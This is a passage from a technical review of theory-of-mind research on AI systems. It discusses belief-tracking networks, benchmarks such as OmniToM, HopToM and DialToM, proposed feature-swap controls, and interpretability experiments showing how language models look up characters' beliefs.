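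The scores for the partner's edges are also suspiciously uniform. With actual answers, the older network got exactly 66.0% for all seven combinations, with the same spread between runs. With learned features, five of the seven combinations scored exactly 66.8%. The network seems to give the same predictions whatever features it receives, in which case the scores can't be used to judge whether those features are useful. It might, for example, be marking every edge as missing, which would score 67% if the partner lacks half of a player's edges. Neither study reports this baseline.

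Finally, Bortoletto and colleagues could not reproduce the 2023 gains with the published code, although the gains were statistically significant in the original runs. Their rerun also predicted the partner's answers less well than the original had, so its features may have been worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because the graph network predicted the answers about as well as the 2023 paper reports and still gained nothing from the features. Bortoletto and colleagues contacted the original researchers, who could not explain the difference or provide their trained models. There seems to be no published reply.

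Other tasks offer more opportunity for belief information to help. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) compares two versions of a network that watches an agent and predicts the agent's intentions. It reports that the version that also learned to predict the agent's beliefs was up to 1.9 points more accurate, at 69.5%. The gain is small but statistically significant, and in many test cases the target was in plain view, so the belief added nothing.

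In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models correct beliefs directly. In their household task, a model coordinates two agents who have seen different parts of what happened in a simulated home. Correct beliefs raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 55% to 75%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B completed two of 40 tasks without them and one with them, because in most attempts it kept exploring and never assigned any work. Three stronger models already succeeded at least 92% of the time, and their rates changed by no more than five percentage points. Accurate beliefs can therefore help, but only if a model is able to use them and still often fails without them.

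None of the MindCraft networks plays the game, so the studies measure how well the networks predict, not whether they help two players finish sooner. An experiment with people suggests that good predictions don't always improve performance. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), 279 participants worked with a software agent that inferred which station they were heading for and fetched the right tool. When the agent shared its guesses about their goals, people thought the collaboration was better, but performance didn't improve.

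### Swapping in another player's beliefs

Removing the belief features takes away any information they contain about Bob, but it also leaves the network with fewer inputs. A better control would keep the number of inputs the same. After training the network normally, researchers could replace Bob's features with those of a player at the same stage of another game with a similar recipe. If the predictions are just as good, the network wasn't relying on anything particular to Bob.

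If they get worse, Bob's beliefs still might not be the reason, because his features could also reveal which material the pair is trying to make or how far they have got. A second swap would replace his features with those for Alice's own beliefs from the same game, which contain the same background information. The network should do better with Bob's features than with Alice's if it depends on information about his beliefs in particular.

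Swapping the features after training shows whether the finished network relies on them. Researchers would have to train another copy on swapped features from the start to find out whether the real features improve on what the network could learn without them. Random numbers are a poorer substitute than swapped features because they don't resemble the network's normal input. In BEDA, random beliefs made some models play much worse than no beliefs at all.

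The most specific test would be to edit one belief in the record. If researchers change "Bob has learned to make redstone" to "Bob has not learned to make redstone", the agent should become more likely to explain redstone to him. Its messages about lime wool should stay the same.

Neither MindCraft study ran these swaps. Bortoletto and colleagues have released their code, including the experiments with actual answers, so other researchers could add them. *Mind or Message?*, a negotiation study by Li and colleagues, ran similar tests on language models and found that they projected their own interests onto others. Besides swapping the model's interests, the study changed other things one at a time. Rewriting a negotiator's messages in a different tone, with every offer unchanged, changed the model's accuracy about that negotiator's top priority by 5.3 points, much less than swapping interests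 did. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference. When its interests were swapped, the model was an outsider to the negotiation. If it had been one of the negotiators, its new interests would have clashed with its own earlier offers.

### Can language models supply the belief labels?

Tests like these require a record of what Bob believed throughout a game, but players can't answer questions after every message without ruining the conversation. A language model could annotate the transcript instead. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, a poster at SIGDIAL 2026, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tested how good such annotations are.

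The study used CReST, a collection of recorded dialogues between a "director", who has an incomplete map of a building, and a "searcher", who walks around it looking for boxes and moving blocks. The two can talk, but the director can't see what the searcher sees. The study covers six dialogues with 1,142 utterances, along with video from a camera on the searcher's head.

After each utterance, annotators updated a record of what each person believed, what each thought the other believed, their goals and commitments, and what they believed in common. Three language models and some human annotators did this without the video. Other people did it with the video, and their annotations served as the standard. A language model then compared the annotations and flagged four kinds of discrepancy: contradictions between the two people's beliefs, false beliefs, unsupported beliefs, and omissions.

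Claude Sonnet 4 had the most discrepancies in every dialogue, with up to 745 in one. Most were unsupported beliefs and contradictions. OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemma had fewer. People without the video rarely added unsupported beliefs, but they too left things out and contradicted the standard. Errors were no more common late in a dialogue than early on, so they don't seem to have accumulated.

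The raw counts need care, because the judge made many mistakes. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked its decisions for one dialogue:

| Annotator | Flagged | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 177 | 155 |
| Gemma | 186 | 147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 |
| People without video | 187 | 98 |

People did slightly worse than two of the models in the first column but clearly better than all three in the second. The counts also penalise annotators who write more, since each additional belief could be wrong.

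Two of the error categories are awkward for a study of theory of mind. In the poster, a contradiction means giving the two people incompatible beliefs about the same thing, and it counts as the most serious error. But Alice and Bob do have incompatible beliefs about the celery, and a correct annotation has to include both. A "false belief" is one that conflicts with what the video shows, but a director with an incomplete map will sometimes be wrong, and a correct annotation has to record that too. Comparison with the human standard should keep correct annotations like these from being counted as errors, provided the judge notices when the standard contains the same disagreement.

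Kowalyshyn and Scheutz attribute much of the trouble to missing perceptual information, and recommend giving models maps or video and letting them express uncertainty. Yin and colleagues' results support this explanation, although they tested newer models. Given a full text record of who went where and who received which message, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.4% of the household agents' beliefs right and GPT-6.1 Sol got 94.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 71.2%, which rose to 92.3% when the researchers also listed which facts about objects' locations each agent had learned.

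## Language models without a belief graph: what they track and how

An ordinary language model has only the text so far and the numbers it computes from that text, with no graph or list of anyone's beliefs. This is now enough to answer the classic first- and second-order false-belief questions, contrary to what Sclar and colleagues expected of larger models in 2023, so external trackers add little there. Harder tests better show whether current models still need an explicit record. Experiments on the models' internal vectors show some of what they use instead.

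### Writing out everyone's beliefs

A model can correctly predict where Alice will look for the celery and still be wrong about what Bob thinks she believes. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models to write down all the beliefs that matter in a story. They used 895 short stories about false beliefs, tactless remarks, hints, persuasion and similar situations, taken from an older benchmark, ToMBench.

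The test has two stages. First, the model lists the facts of the story and then each character's beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Second, it receives a reference list of these propositions and labels each one for seven attributes, including its order, whether it is true, and who has access to the information. In the celery story, "the celery is in the box" would count as private because only Bob knows it. The reference lists contain 22,343 propositions, about a third of which are plain facts about the story.

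The table gives the results in percent. Extraction F1 combines the share of the model's propositions that match the reference with the share of the reference that the model found. The last column gives the model's accuracy on ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories.

| Model (year) | Extraction F1 | "Who has access" labels | All labels | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 61.6 | 66.9 | 85.5 | 80.7 |
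| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 58.0 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 54.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B (2025) | 56.5 | 74.6 | 81.1 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 55.8 | 71.3 | 86.0 | 77.3 |
| Mistral Large 123B (2024) | 53.5 | 74.1 | 84.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 51.6 | 73.9 | 79.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 47.1 | 67.4 | 79.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 42.7 | 57.9 | 64.3 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 37.2 | 56.1 | 62.7 | 60.8 |
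| GPT-5 (2025) | – | 66.9 | 82.9 | – |

The best extraction score was 61.63%, and the best average labelling accuracy was 85.95%. The labelling average overstates the models' ability because some labels are easy to guess. One of the seven labels records special circumstances such as deception. Always answering "neutral" for that label would be right 91.5% of the time, and no model beat that by more than 1.5 points.

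Labels for who has access to a piece of information were among the hardest to get right, although the only options were private, shared and public. Most models did worst when the right answer was "shared". Models also extracted the facts of a story more reliably than the characters' beliefs. Both results suggest that models have difficulty with the second condition for first-order tracking, which limits a person's record to what that person could have learned.

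The benchmark's main weakness is that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists. Bawatneh and colleagues chose it by comparing several models with human annotations of 21 other stories. Its labels matched the human ones 94.4% of the time, but its extraction F1 was only 72.9%. F1 barely changes when the two lists are swapped, so the human lists would probably score about 73% against Claude's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.6% is therefore closer to a realistic maximum than it seems.

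The scores also depend on the judge that decides whether two propositions match. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, F1 rose by 14 to 19 points. Llama agreed less often with human judges, so GPT-5's stricter scores are probably more accurate. Scores also rose by 2 to 7 points when Mistral Large's reference lists replaced Claude's. The ranking of the models hardly changed in either case, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for measuring what share of beliefs they get right.

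Its most informative result may be that models' scores on extraction didn't match their scores on ordinary questions. Gemma 3 27B came second on extraction and last on the questions. A right answer about one belief also doesn't show that a model has the others right. Bawatneh and colleagues found models that answered every question about a story correctly but credited an absent character with knowing what had happened.

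### Questions that need every level

A right answer to a second-order question also doesn't always show second-order reasoning. "Where does Alice think Bob thinks the celery is?" mentions two people, but it can be answered from one event. Alice saw the celery go into the basket while Bob was there, and she didn't see Bob move it later. "Where does Alice think it is?" has the same answer for the same reason. "Where does Bob think Alice thinks it is?" depends on two events, because Bob's own belief about the celery comes from moving it, while his belief about what Alice thinks comes from the earlier placement.

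You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, turn this difference into a measure. For a question about a chain of $k$ people, they take the first person alone, then the first two, and so on, and find the latest event that settles each shortened question. If $s_j$ is the event for the first $j$ people, the question's effective order is the number of different events:

$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k$$

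The question about what Alice thinks Bob thinks has an effective order of 1, and the one about what Bob thinks Alice thinks has an effective order of 2.

By this measure, older benchmarks contain few real higher-order questions. Only 36% of ToMi's second-order questions and 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions have full effective order. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. Hi-ToM also has faulty labels. Each of its 600 questions appears in two formats, and 138 have different "correct" answers in the two formats.

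You et al. built a benchmark, HopToM, in which every main question has full effective order. Its stories include secret observation, lies, misunderstandings and people who are present but not paying attention. They tested four recent models: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives their average accuracy in percent. The results for direct answers cover prose and dialogue versions of the stories, while the second and third rows cover prose only.

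| Method | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| HopTrace (explicit records) | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| Direct answer, extended thinking | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| HopTrace, extended thinking | – | – | – | 83.2 | 85.8 |

When the models answered directly, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92.0% on first-order questions to 32.5% on fourth-order ones. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% to 16.0%, Gemini 3 Flash from 72.5% to 17.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 60.0% to 14.5%. In a small pilot study, people got a third of the questions right overall and about 9% at the top two orders, but they couldn't reread the stories, so comparing their scores with the models' isn't fair.

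HopTrace, You and colleagues' own tracker, uses a language model to convert the story into a list of records. Each record contains what someone learned, who learned it and who knew that they had learned it. A program then looks up the answer in the list. The records distinguish watching openly from watching in secret, so they can represent Alice behind the curtain, a case that SymbolicToM gets wrong. Accuracy fell by 23.5 points when the researchers removed that distinction.

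On first-order questions, HopTrace scored only 1.5 points higher than asking the model to reason step by step. The gain came entirely from DeepSeek, which rose from 76% to 94%. Claude stayed at 93%, and GPT-6 Sol and Gemini did slightly worse with the records. So on questions about what a single person believes, most of these models benefit more from time to reason than from an explicit record. The records start to help at third order, and they still help at fourth and fifth order when the models use extended thinking.

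The 1,000 main questions come from only ten story structures, which You et al. wrote and then varied by changing the names, objects and wording. Each order's score therefore depends on ten underlying puzzles, which may explain why accuracy doesn't fall steadily from one order to the next. Fifth-order answers also tend to be among the first places mentioned in a story, so a model that fails to track the beliefs can still get them right by naming an early place. HopTrace also has an advantage on this benchmark because both use the same definition of what settles a belief. Its lead over step-by-step reasoning was smaller on Hi-ToM (84.9% against 73.3%), which other researchers wrote.

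### Knowing a belief and using it

The fourth condition is that a tracker uses its information about someone's beliefs. Saxena and colleagues tested a simple version of this on three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, and GPT-oss-20B from 2025. In the SimpleToM stories, a character is unaware of something, such as a hidden defect in food they are about to buy. The models answer separate questions about whether the character knows about it, what the character will do next, and whether the character's behaviour is reasonable.

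Llama correctly answered whether the character knew about the defect 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Each question has two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model therefore usually predicted what someone who knew about the defect would do, which is the mistake young children make.

Small additions to the prompt close much of this gap. When the prompt reminded Llama of the character's mental state, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%. Showing it answered examples raised this to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. On DynToM, where mental states change over several scenes, a correct table of those states raised Qwen's score only from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0%, and GPT-oss's from 13.0% to 14.5%. These models needed more than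 an accurate record of mental states, though larger models may not.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations, including counselling sessions and attempts at persuasion, for two tasks. In the first, a model reads part of a conversation and infers a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust in the other person. In the second, it is given only a description of these states and picks the most fitting of four continuations. The table averages the percentages over the three types of conversation.

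| Model (year) | Inferring mental states | Forecasting the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 99 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 95 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 95 | 23 |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 97 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 94 | 20 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 95 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 83 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 31 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 98 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (2025) | 83 | 10 |
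| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 94 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 85 | 9 |
| Mistral Nemo (2024) | 50 | 9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B (2025) | 68 | 6 |

Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that most models can infer mental states but can't use them doesn't explain why the forecasting scores are so low. A model that learned nothing from the description would score about 25%, but half the models scored 11% or less, so something drew them to a wrong option. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options to resemble the real continuation, and some may fit the description better than what the person said next. When the wrong options were taken at random from other conversations, GPT-5's score on one type of conversation rose from 15% to 95%.

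The task has a right answer that an expert can find. In a sample of 20 questions, a professional counsellor got all of them right, while Gemini 3 Pro and a co-author with expertise in dialogue each got 16. But filtering had already removed almost half of the original set, mostly because the human checkers disagreed.

Yadav and colleagues also gave Gemini's reasoning to Mistral Small, whose score on the counselling questions rose from 6% to 60%. They hid the option letters, but the reasoning still showed which options to rule out, so Mistral may only have followed it to Gemini's answer.

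GPT-5 looks much better when it can act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to make simulated people hold particular beliefs by moving people and objects around a building. For example, a model can make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room by bringing both of them there, sending Liam out and then moving Ava. Each task also has a question-and-answer version, in which the model reads a story where the goal has been achieved and answers questions about it.

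The table shows the percentage of tasks with false-belief goals that each model passed. To pass the question version, a model had to answer every question about the goal correctly.

| Model (year) | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 77 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 81 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 81 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 84 | 34 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 10 | 0 |
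| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 7 | 0 |

Three models had a wide gap between answering questions and acting, but GPT-5 had none. GPT-5 failed the questions on 74 tasks that it completed by acting, so its answers did not reliably indicate what it could do. Human participants, whom the researchers had screened with two simple tasks, did worse than GPT-5 and about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Acting is also harder than answering questions for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, such as having to achieve all the goals with one plan instead of considering each question separately. The simulated people always go where the model sends them, which makes the task easier than it would be with real people. Even so, GPT-5 chose its actions according to what each person would see, without an external record of their beliefs.

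Other failures to act on a belief have simpler causes. In one game that BEDA's homeowner lost to the burglar, Li and colleagues found that the agent's last message left out the belief estimates it had received. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a trial in which a vision-language agent stated where it believed a treasure was and then moved the wrong way, apparently because it confused directions relative to itself. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the internal vectors of agents moving around text-based grids often contained information that the agents' behaviour didn't reflect. Those agents had only their own beliefs about the grid to act on, so gaps between belief and action are not specific to theory of mind.

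### How a model looks up a belief

A model without a belief graph must hold information about others' beliefs in its internal vectors. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could recover both what a character in a story believed and what was actually true. A probe shows that information is present but not how the model uses it.

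Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further by changing the vectors and observing the answers. They studied three models from 2024: Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. In their stories, two people work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

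A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector and revises it in a series of layers. Attention lets a later word read information from earlier ones, using dot products much as a memory network does. Prakash and colleagues found that the model first labels people, objects and contents by their order in the story. Carla is the second person, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second content. In Llama-3-70B, the rest happens in these layers:

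| Layers | Where | What the vector contains |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" | "second person" and "second object" |
| 33–38 | "coffee" | copies of both labels, together with "second content" |
| 34–52 | the end of the question | "second content" |
| after 56 | the end of the question | "coffee" |

The model retrieves the answer in two steps. By about layer 34, it has made copies of "second person" and "second object" from the question. Attention matches these with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second content". Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this label to find the word itself. Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback. The stored copy serves as an address, the copy at the end of the question serves as a pointer to it, and the information at that address is the payload.

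### Swapping vectors between two stories

The best evidence for this account is an experiment with an unusual prediction. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, in *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, a poster on the same work, illustrate it with two stories:

| | First event | Second event | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with coffee | coffee |
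| Other story | Carla fills a cup with tea | Bob fills a bottle with water | tea |

The researchers ran the model on both stories and copied the vector at the end of the question from the other story's run into the original's. When they did this after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the vector contained the answer itself.

Copying the vector from the other story into the original between layers 34 and 52 changed the model's answer to "beer", which is not the correct answer in either story. This makes sense if the vector carries the label "first content", which refers to tea in the other story but beer in the original. If the model had already retrieved the word "tea", it would have answered "tea".

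A second experiment tested the order labels stored at the words for the contents, "beer" and "coffee". The researchers reversed the order of the two sentences in a copy of the story, then replaced the original vectors for these words with the vectors from the copy. The words were the same and only their order labels changed. Making this swap between layers 33 and 38 switched the model's answer from "coffee" to "beer".

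In these stories, neither person knows what the other has done, so a model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in Carla's cup. Some versions add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which makes the correct answer "coffee". The model handles this with a third lookback. It creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, then uses that label at later words to retrieve information about the person observed. Changing the vectors for that sentence alone was enough to change the answer up to layer 23, and changing those for the later words alone was enough after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to change both, as one would expect if an address and a pointer have to match. It is less certain what this lookback retrieves, because stories with only two people leave few possibilities to distinguish.

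The experiments use only cases that the model answers correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes. The stories are also simpler than the celery story. Each container is filled only once, so nobody has an outdated belief, and the text explicitly states who can see whom, much like the table of witnesses in Grant and colleagues' network. However, the researchers report that the mechanism carries over to BigToM, whose stories include false beliefs.

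### Lookbacks and edges

The labels stored at "coffee" work much like an edge in Carla's belief graph. They connect a person, an object and its contents, and the model can follow that connection to answer a question. They also keep Carla's information apart from Bob's, as the first condition requires, although the model has no separate graph for either of them.

SymbolicToM updates each witness's graph after each event, so Alice's beliefs are ready before anyone asks about them. A language model reads from left to right and can't revise the vectors of earlier words, so it doesn't delete "celery in basket" or change it to "celery in box" when Bob moves the celery. Instead, it has to find the sentence relevant to the person in question when someone asks. This avoids building $n^m$ graphs for questions that may never be asked, but leaves the model more to do when answering.

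Results from You and colleagues suggest that this last step is where models go wrong on nested questions. They studied two models with published weights, Gemma 4 31B from 2026 and Qwen3-32B from 2025. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's correctly answered a shorter question, for example what Bob believes instead of what Bob thinks Alice believes. When they hid individual paragraphs from the models, they found that the paragraph that mattered most to these answers was usually the one that settled the shorter question, so the models had found a relevant event but for the wrong chain of people.

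The same study found that information about each person passes from that person's name to the end of the question without going through the other people in the chain. The two language models seem to have nothing like SymbolicToM's separate graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes, so they must combine the information about Bob and Alice when they answer.

A lookback is also much harder to inspect than an edge. Anyone can read "celery –in→ basket" in Alice's graph and correct it, but finding the corresponding labels in Llama took dozens of experiments on matched stories, and the labels encode order of mention rather than names.

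### Small networks trained on first-order questions

Large language models learn about beliefs along with everything else in their training text, so it is hard to tell whether answering higher-order belief questions requires other skills, such as general reasoning. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained small networks from scratch only on first-order questions about Sally-Anne stories, then tested them on second- and third-order questions. The main network had 0.37 billion parameters and trained on more than a million examples for each type of story.

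A program generated the stories from an unusual kind of belief graph. Each node represents a character and the container where that character thinks the object is. An edge runs from one character to another if the first was still in the room when the second left. In the celery story, there would be an edge from Bob to Alice because Bob saw her leave and knows what she had seen. The network is given only the text, not the graph.

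The graph determines the answer to each second-order question. If there is an edge from Bob to Alice, Bob knows what Alice believes. Otherwise, he assumes she believes what he does. The same rule gives the right answer for what Alice thinks Bob believes. She assumes he shares her belief about the basket because there is no edge from Alice to Bob.

The networks answered nearly all first-order questions correctly. With three containers to choose from, where guessing would score 33%, the main network correctly answered 56% to 79% of second-order questions and 46% to 69% of third-order questions, depending on the size of the story. Networks with about a billion parameters scored above 80% on both. Wang and Wang think children progress from first-order to higher-order theory of mind without other skills, and they conclude that networks can too.

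But a network could do as well by always answering with the first-named person's own belief. In stories with four characters and four edges, two thirds of the possible pairs have no edge in the relevant direction, so that answer is correct. In a third of the remaining cases, it is also correct because the two people's beliefs happen to agree. If the questions choose characters at random, this shortcut would score 78%, compared with the main network's 79%. In the larger stories, the shortcut would score 73% to 84%, while the network scored 56% to 70%.

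Comparing the results with random guessing therefore overstates them. In You and colleagues' terms, most of these second-order questions have an effective order of 1, so answering them takes only the first-order ability the network had already learned. Separate scores for questions with and without the relevant edge would show whether it had learned anything more.

### What a correct answer leaves open

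If someone photographs the room before Bob moves the celery, the photograph will still show the celery in the basket after he moves it, so it will be out of date, just as Alice's belief is. Psychologists ask "false photograph" questions about cases like this to check whether a person has trouble only with beliefs or with anything that no longer matches the world.

Sahin and colleagues compared how Qwen2.5-14B processes the two kinds of question and ran some further tests on Gemma 2 27B (both models are from 2024). They found a group of attention heads that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads do the same in tasks without people, and even in tasks without ordinary language. A second group in later layers retrieves the answer. The researchers don't rule out that the models also do something specific to beliefs.

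When a model answers "basket", the answer alone doesn't show whether it has attributed a belief to Alice or only found an outdated description of the room. It also doesn't show whether the model worked through each person in the question, or whether it would use the belief in deciding what to tell Alice. Vector swaps like Prakash and colleagues' can address the first question, as can stories in which beliefs and photographs behave differently. If Bob phones Alice to say that the celery is in the fridge, she may believe or doubt him, but the photograph stays the same.
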